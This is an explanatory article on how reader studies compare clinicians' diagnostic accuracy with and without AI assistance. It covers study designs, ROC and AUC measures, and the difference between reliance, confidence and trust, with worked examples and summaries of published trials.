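# Reader studies that compare clinicians with and without AI assistance: design, phases and the measurement of reliance

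## What a reader study measures

In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of patient cases and researchers score their answers against the best available account of what each patient had. When the study tests an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the clinicians interpret cases both with and without its help, and the researchers compare the two sets of scores. In the United States, the maker of software that analyses medical images often has to show that clinicians perform better with it. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on testing software that marks possible abnormalities, treats the reader study as the typical way to show this.

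The *readers* are the clinicians, who may look at scans, tissue slides or written records. A *case* is one patient's images or record, which the reader judges as a unit. The reader sees the AI's output in an *aided reading* but not in an *unaided reading*. Researchers score each reading against the *reference standard*, a diagnosis that may come from a biopsy or a panel of experts. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, add that the reader has to give an objective interpretation, such as a rating of how likely a disease is. Asking clinicians whether they like the software is a survey, and their answers may have little to do with how the software affects their diagnoses.

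*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a reader study that used voice recordings. Each of 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians listened to recordings of 25 people and put each person into one of seven categories, including benign lesions, cancer or its precursors, and a healthy voice. One to two weeks later, the clinicians reviewed the same 25 cases with their earlier answers and a card showing an AI model's category and reasons, and they could keep or change their answers. The reference standard was a specialist's diagnosis after looking at the larynx, with tissue analysis for cancer and its precursors. Across the 800 pairs of readings, the clinicians were right 49.8% of the time without the card and 56.8% with it.

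The usual reader study is a multi-reader multi-case study. One radiologist's improvement on one set of scans might be specific to that radiologist or those scans, so the study uses several readers and many cases, and the analysis has to account for the variation in both. Petrick and colleagues call it a "laboratory" study. Readers often have less information than they would in a clinic, with no patient history or earlier scans, and researchers often *enrich* the set by including more diseased or difficult cases than clinicians would see in practice. These choices help isolate the effect of the AI, but they make the absolute scores a poor guide to how well the same clinicians do at work.

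### A yes or no, and a degree of suspicion

Hou and colleagues could count correct answers across seven categories, but most reader studies ask about one disease. In those studies, a single percentage of correct answers is not enough, because it combines two different mistakes, missing a cancer and raising a false alarm. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that the reader calls diseased, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy.

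Suppose a reader looks at nine chest X-rays, four with a tumour and five without, and rates her suspicion of each from 0 to 100. The four with a tumour get 90, 70, 60 and 30. The five healthy ones get 65, 40, 20, 10 and 5. If she recalls every patient whom she rates at 50 or more, she catches three tumours out of four and wrongly recalls one healthy patient out of five. With a stricter or a laxer cut-off, the same ratings give different results:

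| Recalls patients rated at or above | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| 50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| 25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every cut-off. The area under it, the *AUC*, is the chance that a random diseased case gets a higher rating than a random healthy one. Four diseased and five healthy cases form 20 pairs of one diseased and one healthy case. The tumours rated 90 and 70 outrank all five healthy cases, the one rated 60 outranks four, and the one rated 30 outranks three. The diseased case therefore ranks higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.85. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

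The yes/no decision and the suspicion rating can change independently. If the AI prompts this reader to raise the third tumour from 60 to 68, it now outranks every healthy case and the AUC rises to 0.90, but with the cut-off at 50 she recalls the same patients as before. If the AI instead leaves her ratings unchanged but makes her more cautious, so that she recalls every patient she rates 25 or higher, her sensitivity rises from 75% to 100%, her specificity falls from 80% to 60%, and the AUC stays the same.

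For this reason the FDA suggests collecting a yes/no answer of the kind a clinician would act on, followed immediately by a rating consistent with it. It recommends a summary of the ROC curve, such as AUC, for the main analysis, along with sensitivity and specificity calculated from the yes/no answers rather than the ratings. (AUC can also mislead, as *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* argues for CT scans of the colon.) *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* shows why all three numbers are useful. With AI, the sensitivity of five readers of difficult brain scans rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, while their specificity fell from 88.8% to 84.0%. Their AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.93, so they were probably better at telling strokes from non-strokes. Without the AUC, the changes in sensitivity and specificity might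 have been explained by the readers calling stroke more readily.

### Accuracy, reliance, confidence and trust

All these scores measure only whether accuracy changed. Papers often use that result as a proxy for whether the AI changed readers' decisions, and for whether it changed their confidence or their opinion of the AI.

A hypothetical radiologist reads 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia. Without AI, she gets 80 right, and her stated certainty averages 80%. She then sees the AI's answer for each X-ray and changes 12 of her diagnoses, six from wrong to right and six from right to wrong. She still gets 80 right, but her average certainty rises to 90%. On a questionnaire, her rating of the AI's trustworthiness falls from 5 out of 7 to 3 because a couple of its mistakes were obvious.

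The clinician's accuracy did not change, but the AI changed her decisions in 12 of 100 cases. Her confidence rose and her trust in the AI fell. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the AI had no effect, and one who had only her questionnaire answers might guess that she was ignoring it.

*Reliance* is how much the AI's output changes a reader's decisions. In the six cases where the radiologist changed a right answer to a wrong one, she followed the AI when it was wrong, which is *over-reliance*. Another 14 of her answers were wrong both before and after she saw the AI's output. If the AI was right in eight of those cases and she rejected its answer, that is *under-reliance*. *Confidence* is how certain she says she is of a particular diagnosis, and *calibration* is how closely that certainty matches how often she is right. On average, her calibration was good before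 she saw the AI's output (80% certain, 80% right) and worse afterwards. *Trust* is her attitude towards the AI, which is different from acting on its output.

The average gain in the study of voice recordings also combines improvements and losses. Accuracy rose by seven percentage points because 99 answers went from wrong to right and 43 went from right to wrong. Where the model's category was correct, the clinicians' accuracy rose by 14.7 points; where it was incorrect, their accuracy fell by 8.7. Hou and colleagues found no clear sign that the clinicians were distinguishing good advice from bad, but the clinicians weren't simply following the model either. For those two changes to average out at seven points, the model must have been right in about two thirds of the readings, so a clinician who always copied its category would have scored around 67%, about ten points above the aided clinicians'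 accuracy. The average accuracy is therefore compatible with a good deal of both over-reliance and under-reliance.

Studies measure trust less often and more loosely. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians and other health workers using AI, 57 of which measured trust explicitly. Of those, 41 relied on self-report, with scales that could cover confidence, willingness to use the system and perceived accuracy as well as trust. Only 17 looked at behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the AI, and six checked whether trust matched the AI's correctness. The measures varied too much for the reviewers to say how far stated trust differs from actual reliance, or in which direction.

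### Second reader or concurrent aid

One of the two main ways clinicians use AI is as a *second reader*, where the clinician finishes an ordinary interpretation before seeing the AI's output. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 mammography study, used this design. Seven radiologists looked at each of 122 mammograms and decided whether to recall the patient. They then saw the software's marks, each scored from 0 to 100, and could add or remove areas of concern.

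In *concurrent reading*, the AI's output is available from the start. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), eight pathologists examined tissue slides alongside the AI's probability score and a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image.

A good result with AI as a second reader may not carry over to concurrent reading, or the reverse. A second reader shows its marks after the clinician has searched the whole image, so they mostly give the clinician a chance to catch what the search missed, though this requires a further look. In concurrent reading, the marks can steer the search itself. That may save time, but a clinician who goes straight to the marked spots may give the rest of the image less attention and so be more likely to miss a lesion that the AI has also missed. The FDA lists the timing of the output among the factors that can affect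 clinicians' performance, and says that the readings in a study should match the product's intended use.

There is little direct evidence comparing AI used as a second reader with AI used concurrently. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) covers studies of AI for finding lung nodules on CT scans. In the five studies that used AI as a second reader, sensitivity ranged from 20.9% to 73.5% without AI and from 38% to 85.7% with it. In the three that used it concurrently, the ranges were 64% to 72% and 80% to 84%. Sensitivity was higher with AI in both groups, but the scans, readers and software differed too much between studies to rank the two uses on these figures.

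Neither second-reader nor concurrent use of AI has a statistically significant pooled effect on reading time, although this is where one would most expect the two to differ. The estimates are 78 seconds more per case for second-reader use and 11 seconds less for concurrent use. The interval around the concurrent estimate runs from about eight minutes saved to eight minutes added, and Singh and colleagues warn that their intervals are probably too narrow.

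### From computer-aided detection to current studies

Reader studies are older than the present generation of AI. The FDA first approved a device with neural-network processors in 1995, a semi-automated reader of cervical smear slides. For years afterwards, the typical product in radiology was *computer-aided detection*, software that marks suspicious places on an image and leaves the interpretation to the clinician. The Gray Sheet's *FDA Panel Backs Testing Of Concurrent And Sequential Mammography CAD* (2008) reported that in March 2008 a panel of FDA advisers recommended that makers of such software for mammography test it both as a second reader and as a concurrent aid. The agency issued its guidance on these studies in 2012 and still maintains it. The guidance pairs second-reader use with aided and unaided readings in the same session, and concurrent use with readings in separate sessions.

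The AI output shown to readers has changed more than the design of the studies. In *AD-CARE* (2026), neurologists and radiologists diagnosed 100 people as having Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or neither. They did this once from the scans and test results alone and once with a structured report from an agent built on a language model, which they could accept, modify or reject.

Studies comparing clinicians with and without AI are now common. Strong and colleagues counted 88 studies of diagnosis among their 140. Of these 88, 67 made this comparison, and in 42 of those, clinicians interpreted cases under both conditions. Tests of AI alone can still far outnumber such comparisons. For fractures on CT scans, *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pooled 29 evaluations of AI alone and only three of clinicians using AI.

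Of the 88 diagnostic studies, 75 reported a benefit, 11 were neutral or mixed, and two were negative. Strong and colleagues caution against reading this count as an estimate of how well the AI works, since each study chose its own outcome. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025) offer a stricter test in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*. They screened 10,811 records and found 34 multi-reader studies of cancer imaging, with a median of 5.5 readers each. In the 23 studies they could pool, sensitivity was 0.66 without AI and 0.79 with it, and specificity was 0.82 without AI and 0.87 with it. They describe the overall difference as "not statistically significant".

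That verdict needs some caution because the comparison behind it is a weak way to detect an effect. The same readers had usually read the same cases with and without AI, so the natural analysis would use the difference within each study. Only two of the studies reported that difference with a confidence interval, so Zhao and colleagues had to compare two pooled averages, each with a wide interval.

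Results vary between studies. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, AI alone detected 81.7% of cases of intussusception, a bowel obstruction in children. When three radiologists used it, their sensitivity fell from 49.7% to 47.6% and their specificity rose from 77.1% to 93%, so they seem to have used the AI to dismiss suspected cases rather than to find disease. The reader's experience also matters. In a Singapore mammography study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, the sensitivity of senior trainees rose from 55.4% to 64.1%, while that of consultants rose from 68.5% to 70.5%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

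Some of the reported benefit may also come from how researchers arranged the readings. Zhao and colleagues had concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies they reviewed, mainly because of the order in which readers saw the cases. The aided reading often came second, when a reader might remember the case or benefit from another look. Many studies leave a *washout*, an interval meant to let that memory fade, but some left none and others did not report whether they had one. When the reviewers excluded seven such studies, pooled sensitivity still rose with AI, from 0.61 to 0.74. The missing washouts therefore do not explain the whole gain, though readers may still benefit from the first reading even after a washout.

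## Arranging the readings with and without AI

When aided readings are more accurate than unaided ones, the AI is only one possible reason. The aided readers may have been more skilled, their cases may have been easier, or they may have had more practice by the time they saw the AI's output. Researchers can arrange the readings in four main ways, and each rules out only some of these explanations.

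| Arrangement | What it holds constant | What it cannot separate from the AI's effect | Cost | Does it show changes on individual cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Parallel groups*: different readers with and without AI | The cases | Differences in skill between the groups | Many readers | No |
| The same readers on different cases | The readers | Differences in difficulty between the sets of cases | Many cases | No |
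| *Crossover*: the same readers and cases in separate sessions | The readers and the cases | Memory of the first reading | Twice as many readings, with a wait between sessions | Yes, mixed with the reader's ordinary inconsistency |
| *Sequential*: the same readers and cases, just before and just after the AI's output appears | The readers, the cases and the session | The benefit of a second look | One extra answer per case | Yes |

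Random assignment solves much of the problem in the first two arrangements. If researchers randomly choose which readers get the AI, or which cases a reader sees with it, any remaining difference in reader skill or case difficulty is due to chance and tends to shrink as the study grows. In a sequential design, random assignment can't separate the effect of the second look from the effect of the AI, because every reader gets both together.

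The last column matters for measuring reliance. To tell whether a radiologist dropped a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's output, researchers need her answers on the same case with and without AI. With parallel groups, they can see that readers with AI did worse on a particular X-ray than readers without it, but not which of the aided readers would have got it right alone. A crossover supplies both answers. However, radiologists sometimes change their answers when they read the same X-ray twice without AI, so some of the changes in a crossover are not caused by the AI.

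### Different readers in each group

Many trials of language models use parallel groups. An early example, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their usual reference sources, and each physician had an hour to complete up to six written cases. Graders who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was two percentage points, with a 95% interval from four points worse to eight points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians had room to improve.

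The interval is wide partly because the two groups contained different people. When planning the trial, Goh and colleagues assumed that differences between physicians would account for 5% to 15% of the variation in scores, a share called the *intraclass correlation* (ρ). In a parallel-group trial, a physician's general skill raises or lowers the average of only one group. If the same physician does half the cases with AI and half without, her skill affects both averages and cancels out of the difference between them.

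A parallel-group trial needs more readers than a study in which everyone works under both conditions, and the ratio grows with the number of cases each reader completes. If that number is *m*, the parallel-group trial needs about (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) / (1 − ρ) times as many readers. With the values of ρ that Goh and colleagues assumed, the ratio is between 1.3 and 1.9 for five cases per reader, and between about 4 and 12 for 60. These figures are rough, because the formula assumes that the AI helps every reader equally and ignores differences in difficulty between cases. Still, they suggest why parallel groups are more practical in a trial with a handful of long written cases than in a radiology study with dozens of images per reader.

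Later parallel-group trials have mostly found larger gains. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, a trial of 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, found a significant improvement with GPT-4o. In a trial in Pakistan led from LUMS, a university in Lahore, physicians first took a course on using AI. Accuracy was 71.4% with the model and 42.6% without it.

Parallel groups also suit comparisons of several versions of AI assistance, since a reader can see a case for the first time under only one version. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked either with traditional resources or with a language model whose assessment they saw before or after giving their own. Average accuracy was 85% when the model's assessment came first, 82% when the clinician's did, and 75% with traditional resources. The two orders did not differ significantly. *The effect of medical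 explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared different formats of advice on radiology cases. Physicians who saw the model's standard output scored 5.0 points higher than the control group, but the interval ran from 1.8 points lower to 11.8 points higher.

A trial can also use a sequential design within one of its groups. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written kidney cases to 97 clinicians, about three quarters of them kidney specialists. The 44 in the control group answered without AI. The other 53 answered, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the clinician's top three.

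Final accuracy was 57.5% in the AI group and 37.2% in the control group, a difference of 20 percentage points. But the AI group had scored 25.4% before seeing the AI's suggestions, so it improved by 32 points on its own initial answers. The 12-point gap between the control group's answers and the AI group's initial answers could reflect chance differences between the clinicians, such as their median experience, which was 15 years in the control group and 10 in the AI group. It could also mean that clinicians who knew help was coming put less effort into their first answers.

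The 20-point figure is the better estimate of what the AI adds, because the control group knew that their first answers would be final. Bentegeac and colleagues still needed the initial answers to see how clinicians handled the advice, which they could not have learned by comparing the two groups' final scores. In 178 cases, the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and the clinician's final answer was right in 85 of them.

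#### Trials in live care

In live care, parallel groups may be the only workable design. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) in Kenya to use a medical records system with or without a language model. They judged that an officer could not realistically switch between the two, because using the model could affect how the officer treated patients without it.

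Agweyu and colleagues' main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the officer and the clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The change of direction probably reflects how unevenly the two groups were spread over the 16 clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. The trial randomised the 103 officers rather than the more than 9,000 patients, which leaves more room for chance imbalances. It was also difficult to keep the groups apart, and a configuration error gave some officers in the control group access to the model for a time.

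A sequential design can work in live care if the study evaluates the clinician's plan rather than the patient's recovery. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. On-site physicians examined the same patients and assessed both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Each patient can follow only one of the two plans, so researchers cannot observe how that patient would have fared under the other.

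### How a crossover cancels a session effect

Radiologists can read the same scan more than once, so a study can use a crossover design, in which each reader interprets every case both with and without AI. In the basic version, researchers randomly split the cases into groups A and B. In the first session, every reader interprets group A without AI and group B with it. After a washout period, every reader interprets all the cases again with the conditions swapped.

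Suppose readers working alone in the first session would get 70% of group A right and 60% of group B, which happens to be harder. The AI adds six percentage points, and practice adds four to every reading in the second session.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Aided minus unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Unaided: 70% | Aided: 80% | +10 |
| Group B | Aided: 66% | Unaided: 64% | +2 |

Group A gains 10 points, which is the AI's effect plus the practice effect (6 + 4). Group B gains only 2 points (6 − 4), because its unaided reading came second and benefited from practice. The average of the two gains is 6 points, the true effect of the AI, and half the difference between them is 4 points, the practice effect.

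Now suppose that every reader starts unaided. In the first session they score 70% on group A and 60% on group B, an average of 65%. In the second, with both AI and practice, they score 80% and 70%, an average of 75%. The AI appears to add ten points, but four of them came from practice, and the two effects can't be separated using these data. Recruiting more readers would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't correct the error.

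*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* cannot separate the effect of the model's suggestions from the effect of a second attempt. In the study, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases without help, then diagnosed the same cases later that day with a language model's suggestions. They could not look anything up in between, which removes one other source of improvement, but they might have done better the second time even without the model.

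Swapping the conditions cancels a session effect only if the analysis gives both case groups equal weight. If group A held three quarters of the cases in the example and the researchers pooled all the readings, they would find a gain of eight points. Averaging the two groups' gains avoids this. The session effect must also be the same for aided and unaided readings, so swapping the conditions does not remove a carry-over effect. For example, if readers remember the AI's answers on group B and score two further points when they read those cases unaided in the second session, the gain in group B falls to zero, and the study estimates the AI's effect at five points instead of six.

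Researchers can also vary the order between readers, so that half do all their unaided readings first and the other half do all their aided readings first. This is simpler to run, since each reader has only one condition per session, but it works best with an even number of readers who improve with practice at a similar rate. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* had three radiologists, who could not be split evenly. Each read 50 X-rays twice, and the researchers arranged the cases so that the aided reading was equally likely to come first or second.

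A study with more than two conditions can apply the same idea with a *Latin square*, which the FDA suggests as one way to randomise a reader study. The rows are groups of cases, the columns are sessions, and each condition appears once in every row and column. This prevents any condition from having more than its share of late sessions or easy cases.

The FDA also says that having every reader read every case gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. It accepts other arrangements where this isn't feasible, such as in studies of current patients who can't each be assessed by several clinicians. If the aided and unaided readings use different cases, it recommends drawing both sets from the same population.

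### Three designs in one experiment

These arrangements could produce different results for the same AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that can test this, because it used three designs in one experiment with 227 radiologists.

The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. They read them under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was CheXpert, a model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, which used only the image to give a probability for each of several abnormalities. The clinical history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

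For each possible abnormality, the radiologists used a slider to give their own probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Five chest specialists at another hospital provided the reference standard. An abnormality counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. The main results cover two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

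#### Why one design was not enough

Agarwal and colleagues had every radiologist work under all four conditions. They ruled out parallel groups because radiologists differ widely in skill and are expensive to recruit, so that design could have detected only a very large effect.

In the first design, 159 radiologists each read the cases of 60 patients, 15 under each condition, with the conditions in random order. No radiologist saw the same patient twice, so none could remember an earlier reading. Random assignment kept the sets of cases similar. For example, the share of patients with cloudy areas in the lungs ranged from 14.9% to 16.6% across the four conditions. But this design could not measure how a radiologist's judgement of a particular patient changed with the AI, which Agarwal and colleagues also wanted to know.

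In the second design, a crossover with four conditions, 33 radiologists each read the same 60 patients' cases under every condition, for 240 readings each. The readings took place over four sessions at least two weeks apart. Each session included all four conditions, and each patient's case was read under a different condition each time. Agarwal and colleagues needed a partner who could guarantee that the radiologists would keep taking part for months, and they found one in a Vietnamese hospital group. At the roughly $10 per reading they paid elsewhere, each radiologist would have cost $2,400, compared with $600 in the first design.

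In the crossover, radiologists reading without AI might remember its prediction for the same patient from an earlier session. The third design prevented this by having 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then the same 50 with it. It resembles a sequential design, except that the radiologists finished all the unaided readings before starting the aided ones. Its drawback is that every aided reading was also a second reading, so Agarwal and colleagues used the first two designs to check whether practice alone improved accuracy.

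#### The average results

The AI's AUC of 0.85 was higher than those of 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of the AI's and the radiologists' predictions would have reached 0.88, so each could have gained from the other's predictions. The radiologists did respond to the AI, as the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3% when they could see its predictions.

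AI did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the reference standard, so giving a 30% probability to an absent abnormality counts as a distance of 0.30. The average distance was 0.226 with the X-ray alone. Adding AI increased it by 0.003 (95% interval about −0.005 to +0.011), while adding the clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. The AI also made the radiologists about 4% slower.

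The average effect was small because gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Radiologists did better with AI when it gave an abnormality a probability near zero, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own judgement.

The AI's lead over the radiologists depends partly on the reference standard. Agarwal and colleagues tried replacing the five specialists with the pooled judgement of the other participants, who had the clinical history but no AI. The AI outperformed only 43% of radiologists against that standard, which makes it less surprising that following the AI more closely did not help. The average effect of the AI stayed small under every alternative standard they tried, ranging from 0.006 closer to the standard to 0.019 further away.

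#### How far the designs agreed

The three designs gave similar estimates of the AI's average effect. In the table below, a negative number means the radiologists' probabilities moved closer to the AI's prediction or to the reference standard. The ranges for the crossover cover its four sessions.

| Design | Radiologists | Change in distance from the AI's prediction | Change in distance from the reference standard |
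|---|---|---|---|
| Different cases under each condition | 159 | −0.040 | +0.002 |
| Crossover over four sessions | 33 | −0.039 to −0.030 | −0.002 to +0.009 |
| Same cases, unaided then aided | 35 | −0.046 | +0.002 |

Statistical tests found no sign that the AI's effect differed between designs or sessions, but they could have missed a modest bias in one design because the margin of error on each difference in accuracy effects was about 0.02, roughly twice the benefit of the clinical history. The designs also used different radiologists. Those in the crossover recommended treatment or follow-up in 40% of their readings, compared with 27% in the first design and 23% in the third.

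Practice can distort comparisons of reading time. In the crossover, the time radiologists spent on an unaided reading fell by about 80 seconds between the first and fourth sessions as they got used to the software. Using the AI added about six seconds. If everyone had started without AI and finished with it, the AI would have appeared to save more than a minute per patient. The crossover avoids this error because each session included both aided and unaided readings. The third design has no such safeguard, and Agarwal and colleagues left it out of their analysis of reading time.

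They found no evidence that order affected accuracy. In the crossover's unaided readings, however, the average distance from the reference standard fell by 0.023 from the first session to the last, several times the overall effect of the AI. This drop may be due to chance, but it is a good reason to balance the order even when researchers expect little benefit from practice.

The experiment also contains a small parallel-group comparison. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the first condition each of the 192 radiologists in the first two designs encountered, so the aided and unaided readings came from different people. The radiologists again moved 0.040 closer to the AI's prediction. The estimated effect on accuracy was +0.011, with an interval from about −0.024 to +0.046, roughly four times as wide as in the full analysis. Much of the lost precision comes from having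 only an eighth as many readings, which would widen the interval nearly threefold if the readings were independent. The rest probably comes from differences in skill between the groups.

### Choosing an arrangement

The arrangement of the readings depends first on whether readers can go back to working without the AI as if they had never used it. If they can't, because they learn something lasting from the AI or because they are treating current patients, the study needs parallel groups and enough readers to average out differences in skill.

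If readers can switch between conditions, the choice between giving them the same cases or different cases with and without AI depends on whether the study needs two answers from the same reader on the same case. A study that measures only average accuracy doesn't need them. When suitable cases are plentiful and readers can't easily return for another session, giving each reader different cases in the two conditions keeps memory of an earlier reading from affecting the results.

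A study of how the AI changes individual diagnoses needs each reader's answer to a case both with and without the AI. The choice of design then depends on how the AI is used. The FDA pairs concurrent reading with a crossover design in which the order is balanced, and second-reader use with a sequential design. The sequential design takes a single session, but the gain it measures includes any improvement a second look would have produced without the AI.

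## Asking for a decision before showing the AI's output

In a sequential design, the reader records an initial decision on each case just before seeing the AI's output and a final decision just after. The design is common. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a 2021 review of 38 studies of chest imaging, counted 20 that used AI as a second reader in a sequential test and 19 that gave readers the AI's output from the start.

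Researchers use this design partly because it is faster. In *Computer Aided Diagnosis of Pulmonary Nodules*, 146 observers read 40 chest X-rays, first without and then with a computer's marks. A crossover design would have required all 146 to come back for another session.

The sequential design also removes most of the variation between a reader's sessions, because the reader begins the aided reading with the impression she formed moments earlier. This variation can be large. In one experiment, five radiologists and three residents looked for lung nodules on 300 chest X-rays using *bone suppression*, software that makes a copy of the X-ray with the bones faded out. They read the same cases with the software several times. In 14 cases, a reader gave a nodule the highest possible suspicion score in one reading and overlooked it in another. Researchers running a crossover study have to distinguish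 the AI's effect from this variation.

The gain in precision depends on how strongly the two ratings are correlated. If unaided and aided ratings each have variance σ² and their correlation is *r*, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − *r*). Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues (2010), in *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, measured this correlation for readers looking for polyps on CT scans of the colon. It was 0.71 when the unaided rating came from a separate session and 0.94 when it came just before the aided one. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.58σ² with separate sessions and 0.12σ² with a single session, about a fifth as much.

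A sequential study also records every time a clinician changes their answer. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025), 33 ophthalmologists diagnosed 154 photographs of the retina, then saw an AI's five most likely diagnoses and could revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 73.2%. When the AI's top diagnosis differed from their own, trainees changed their answer 75.4% of the time and experts 42.6%. Of all the changes, 70.4% corrected an error, 6.3% replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another.

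Researchers can also ask clinicians why they made each change. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some changed their diagnostic category because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

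### What else changes between the two answers

The gain of nearly 15 points among the ophthalmologists includes whatever they would have gained by looking at the photographs again. A sequential design can add substantial reading time. In the bone-suppression experiment, the median unaided reading took 22 seconds and the second look added another 12. When the same readers had the software from the start, they took 21 to 23 seconds. With more time, readers may also find more things that aren't there, but any improvement the extra time does bring will look like an effect of the AI.

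Readers may also put less effort into an answer they know they can revise. The FDA warns that they may *undercall* the unaided reading. A radiologist might leave a faint shadow unreported, expecting the AI to mark it if it matters. Her initial score is then lower than it would be in ordinary work, and the AI's apparent benefit is larger. This may partly explain the 12-point gap between the two groups' first answers in the kidney trial. Other readers may try harder than usual to beat the software, which would make the AI look less useful than it is.

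A clinician who has recorded a diagnosis may also defend it against AI advice that she would have accepted had she seen it first. In that case, a sequential study underestimates the AI's influence, good or bad, on clinicians who use it concurrently. The experts in Guo and colleagues' study changed their answers less often than the trainees did, which fits this explanation, but they also had better reason to keep their initial answers because more of them were right.

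In this design, readers must complete their own interpretation before they see the AI's output, but a busy radiologist in a clinic may look at the output straight away. Some studies also restrict what readers may change after seeing it. If readers may add findings but not withdraw any, their sensitivity can't fall and their specificity can't rise, however good or bad the AI is. The FDA asks manufacturers to justify such restrictions by reference to clinical practice.

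### Ending some cases after the unaided reading

To reduce undercalling, the FDA suggests ending some randomly chosen cases after the unaided reading. The reader learns which cases these are only after recording her decision on them. Since any initial decision might be her last on that case, she has a reason to take it seriously. The FDA recommends choosing the cases separately for each reader, so that every case still gets an aided reading from at least one reader.

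Suppose ten readers each interpret 100 cases, and a random quarter of each reader's cases end early. The study loses 250 of its 1,000 aided readings, but each case still has seven or eight on average. With only three readers, the researchers couldn't leave the selection entirely to chance. A given case would have a 0.25³, or one in 64, chance of losing all three aided readings, so one or two of the 100 cases would probably have none.

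This remedy weakens the incentive to undercall but doesn't remove it, because the readers in the example still get a second chance on three cases out of four. It also doesn't show how much undercalling took place. The initial decisions on cases that ended early can't be compared with those on cases that continued to find out, because the reader made all of them with the same expectation of a second chance. To measure undercalling, researchers need some unaided readings that the reader knows in advance will be final, either in a separate session or from a separate group of readers.

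### A second look without the AI

Ending cases early also doesn't solve the problem of extra time, so the study needs some cases that readers look at twice without AI. After each initial decision, the software could show the AI's output on a random half of the cases and, on the other half, only ask the reader to look again and confirm or change her answer. Readers shouldn't know which they will get until they have recorded their initial decision.

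Here is how the results might look if ten readers each interpreted 100 cases:

| After the initial decision | Readings | Right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's output | 500 | 350 (70%) | 60 | 15 | 395 (79%) | 9 points |
| Second look alone | 500 | 350 (70%) | 25 | 10 | 365 (73%) | 3 points |

Readers gain nine points after seeing the AI's output and three in the control, where they take a second look without it. The output is therefore responsible for 9 − 3 = 6 points. Readers also abandon 15 right answers after seeing the output, but these should not all be attributed to the AI, since readers abandon ten in the control.

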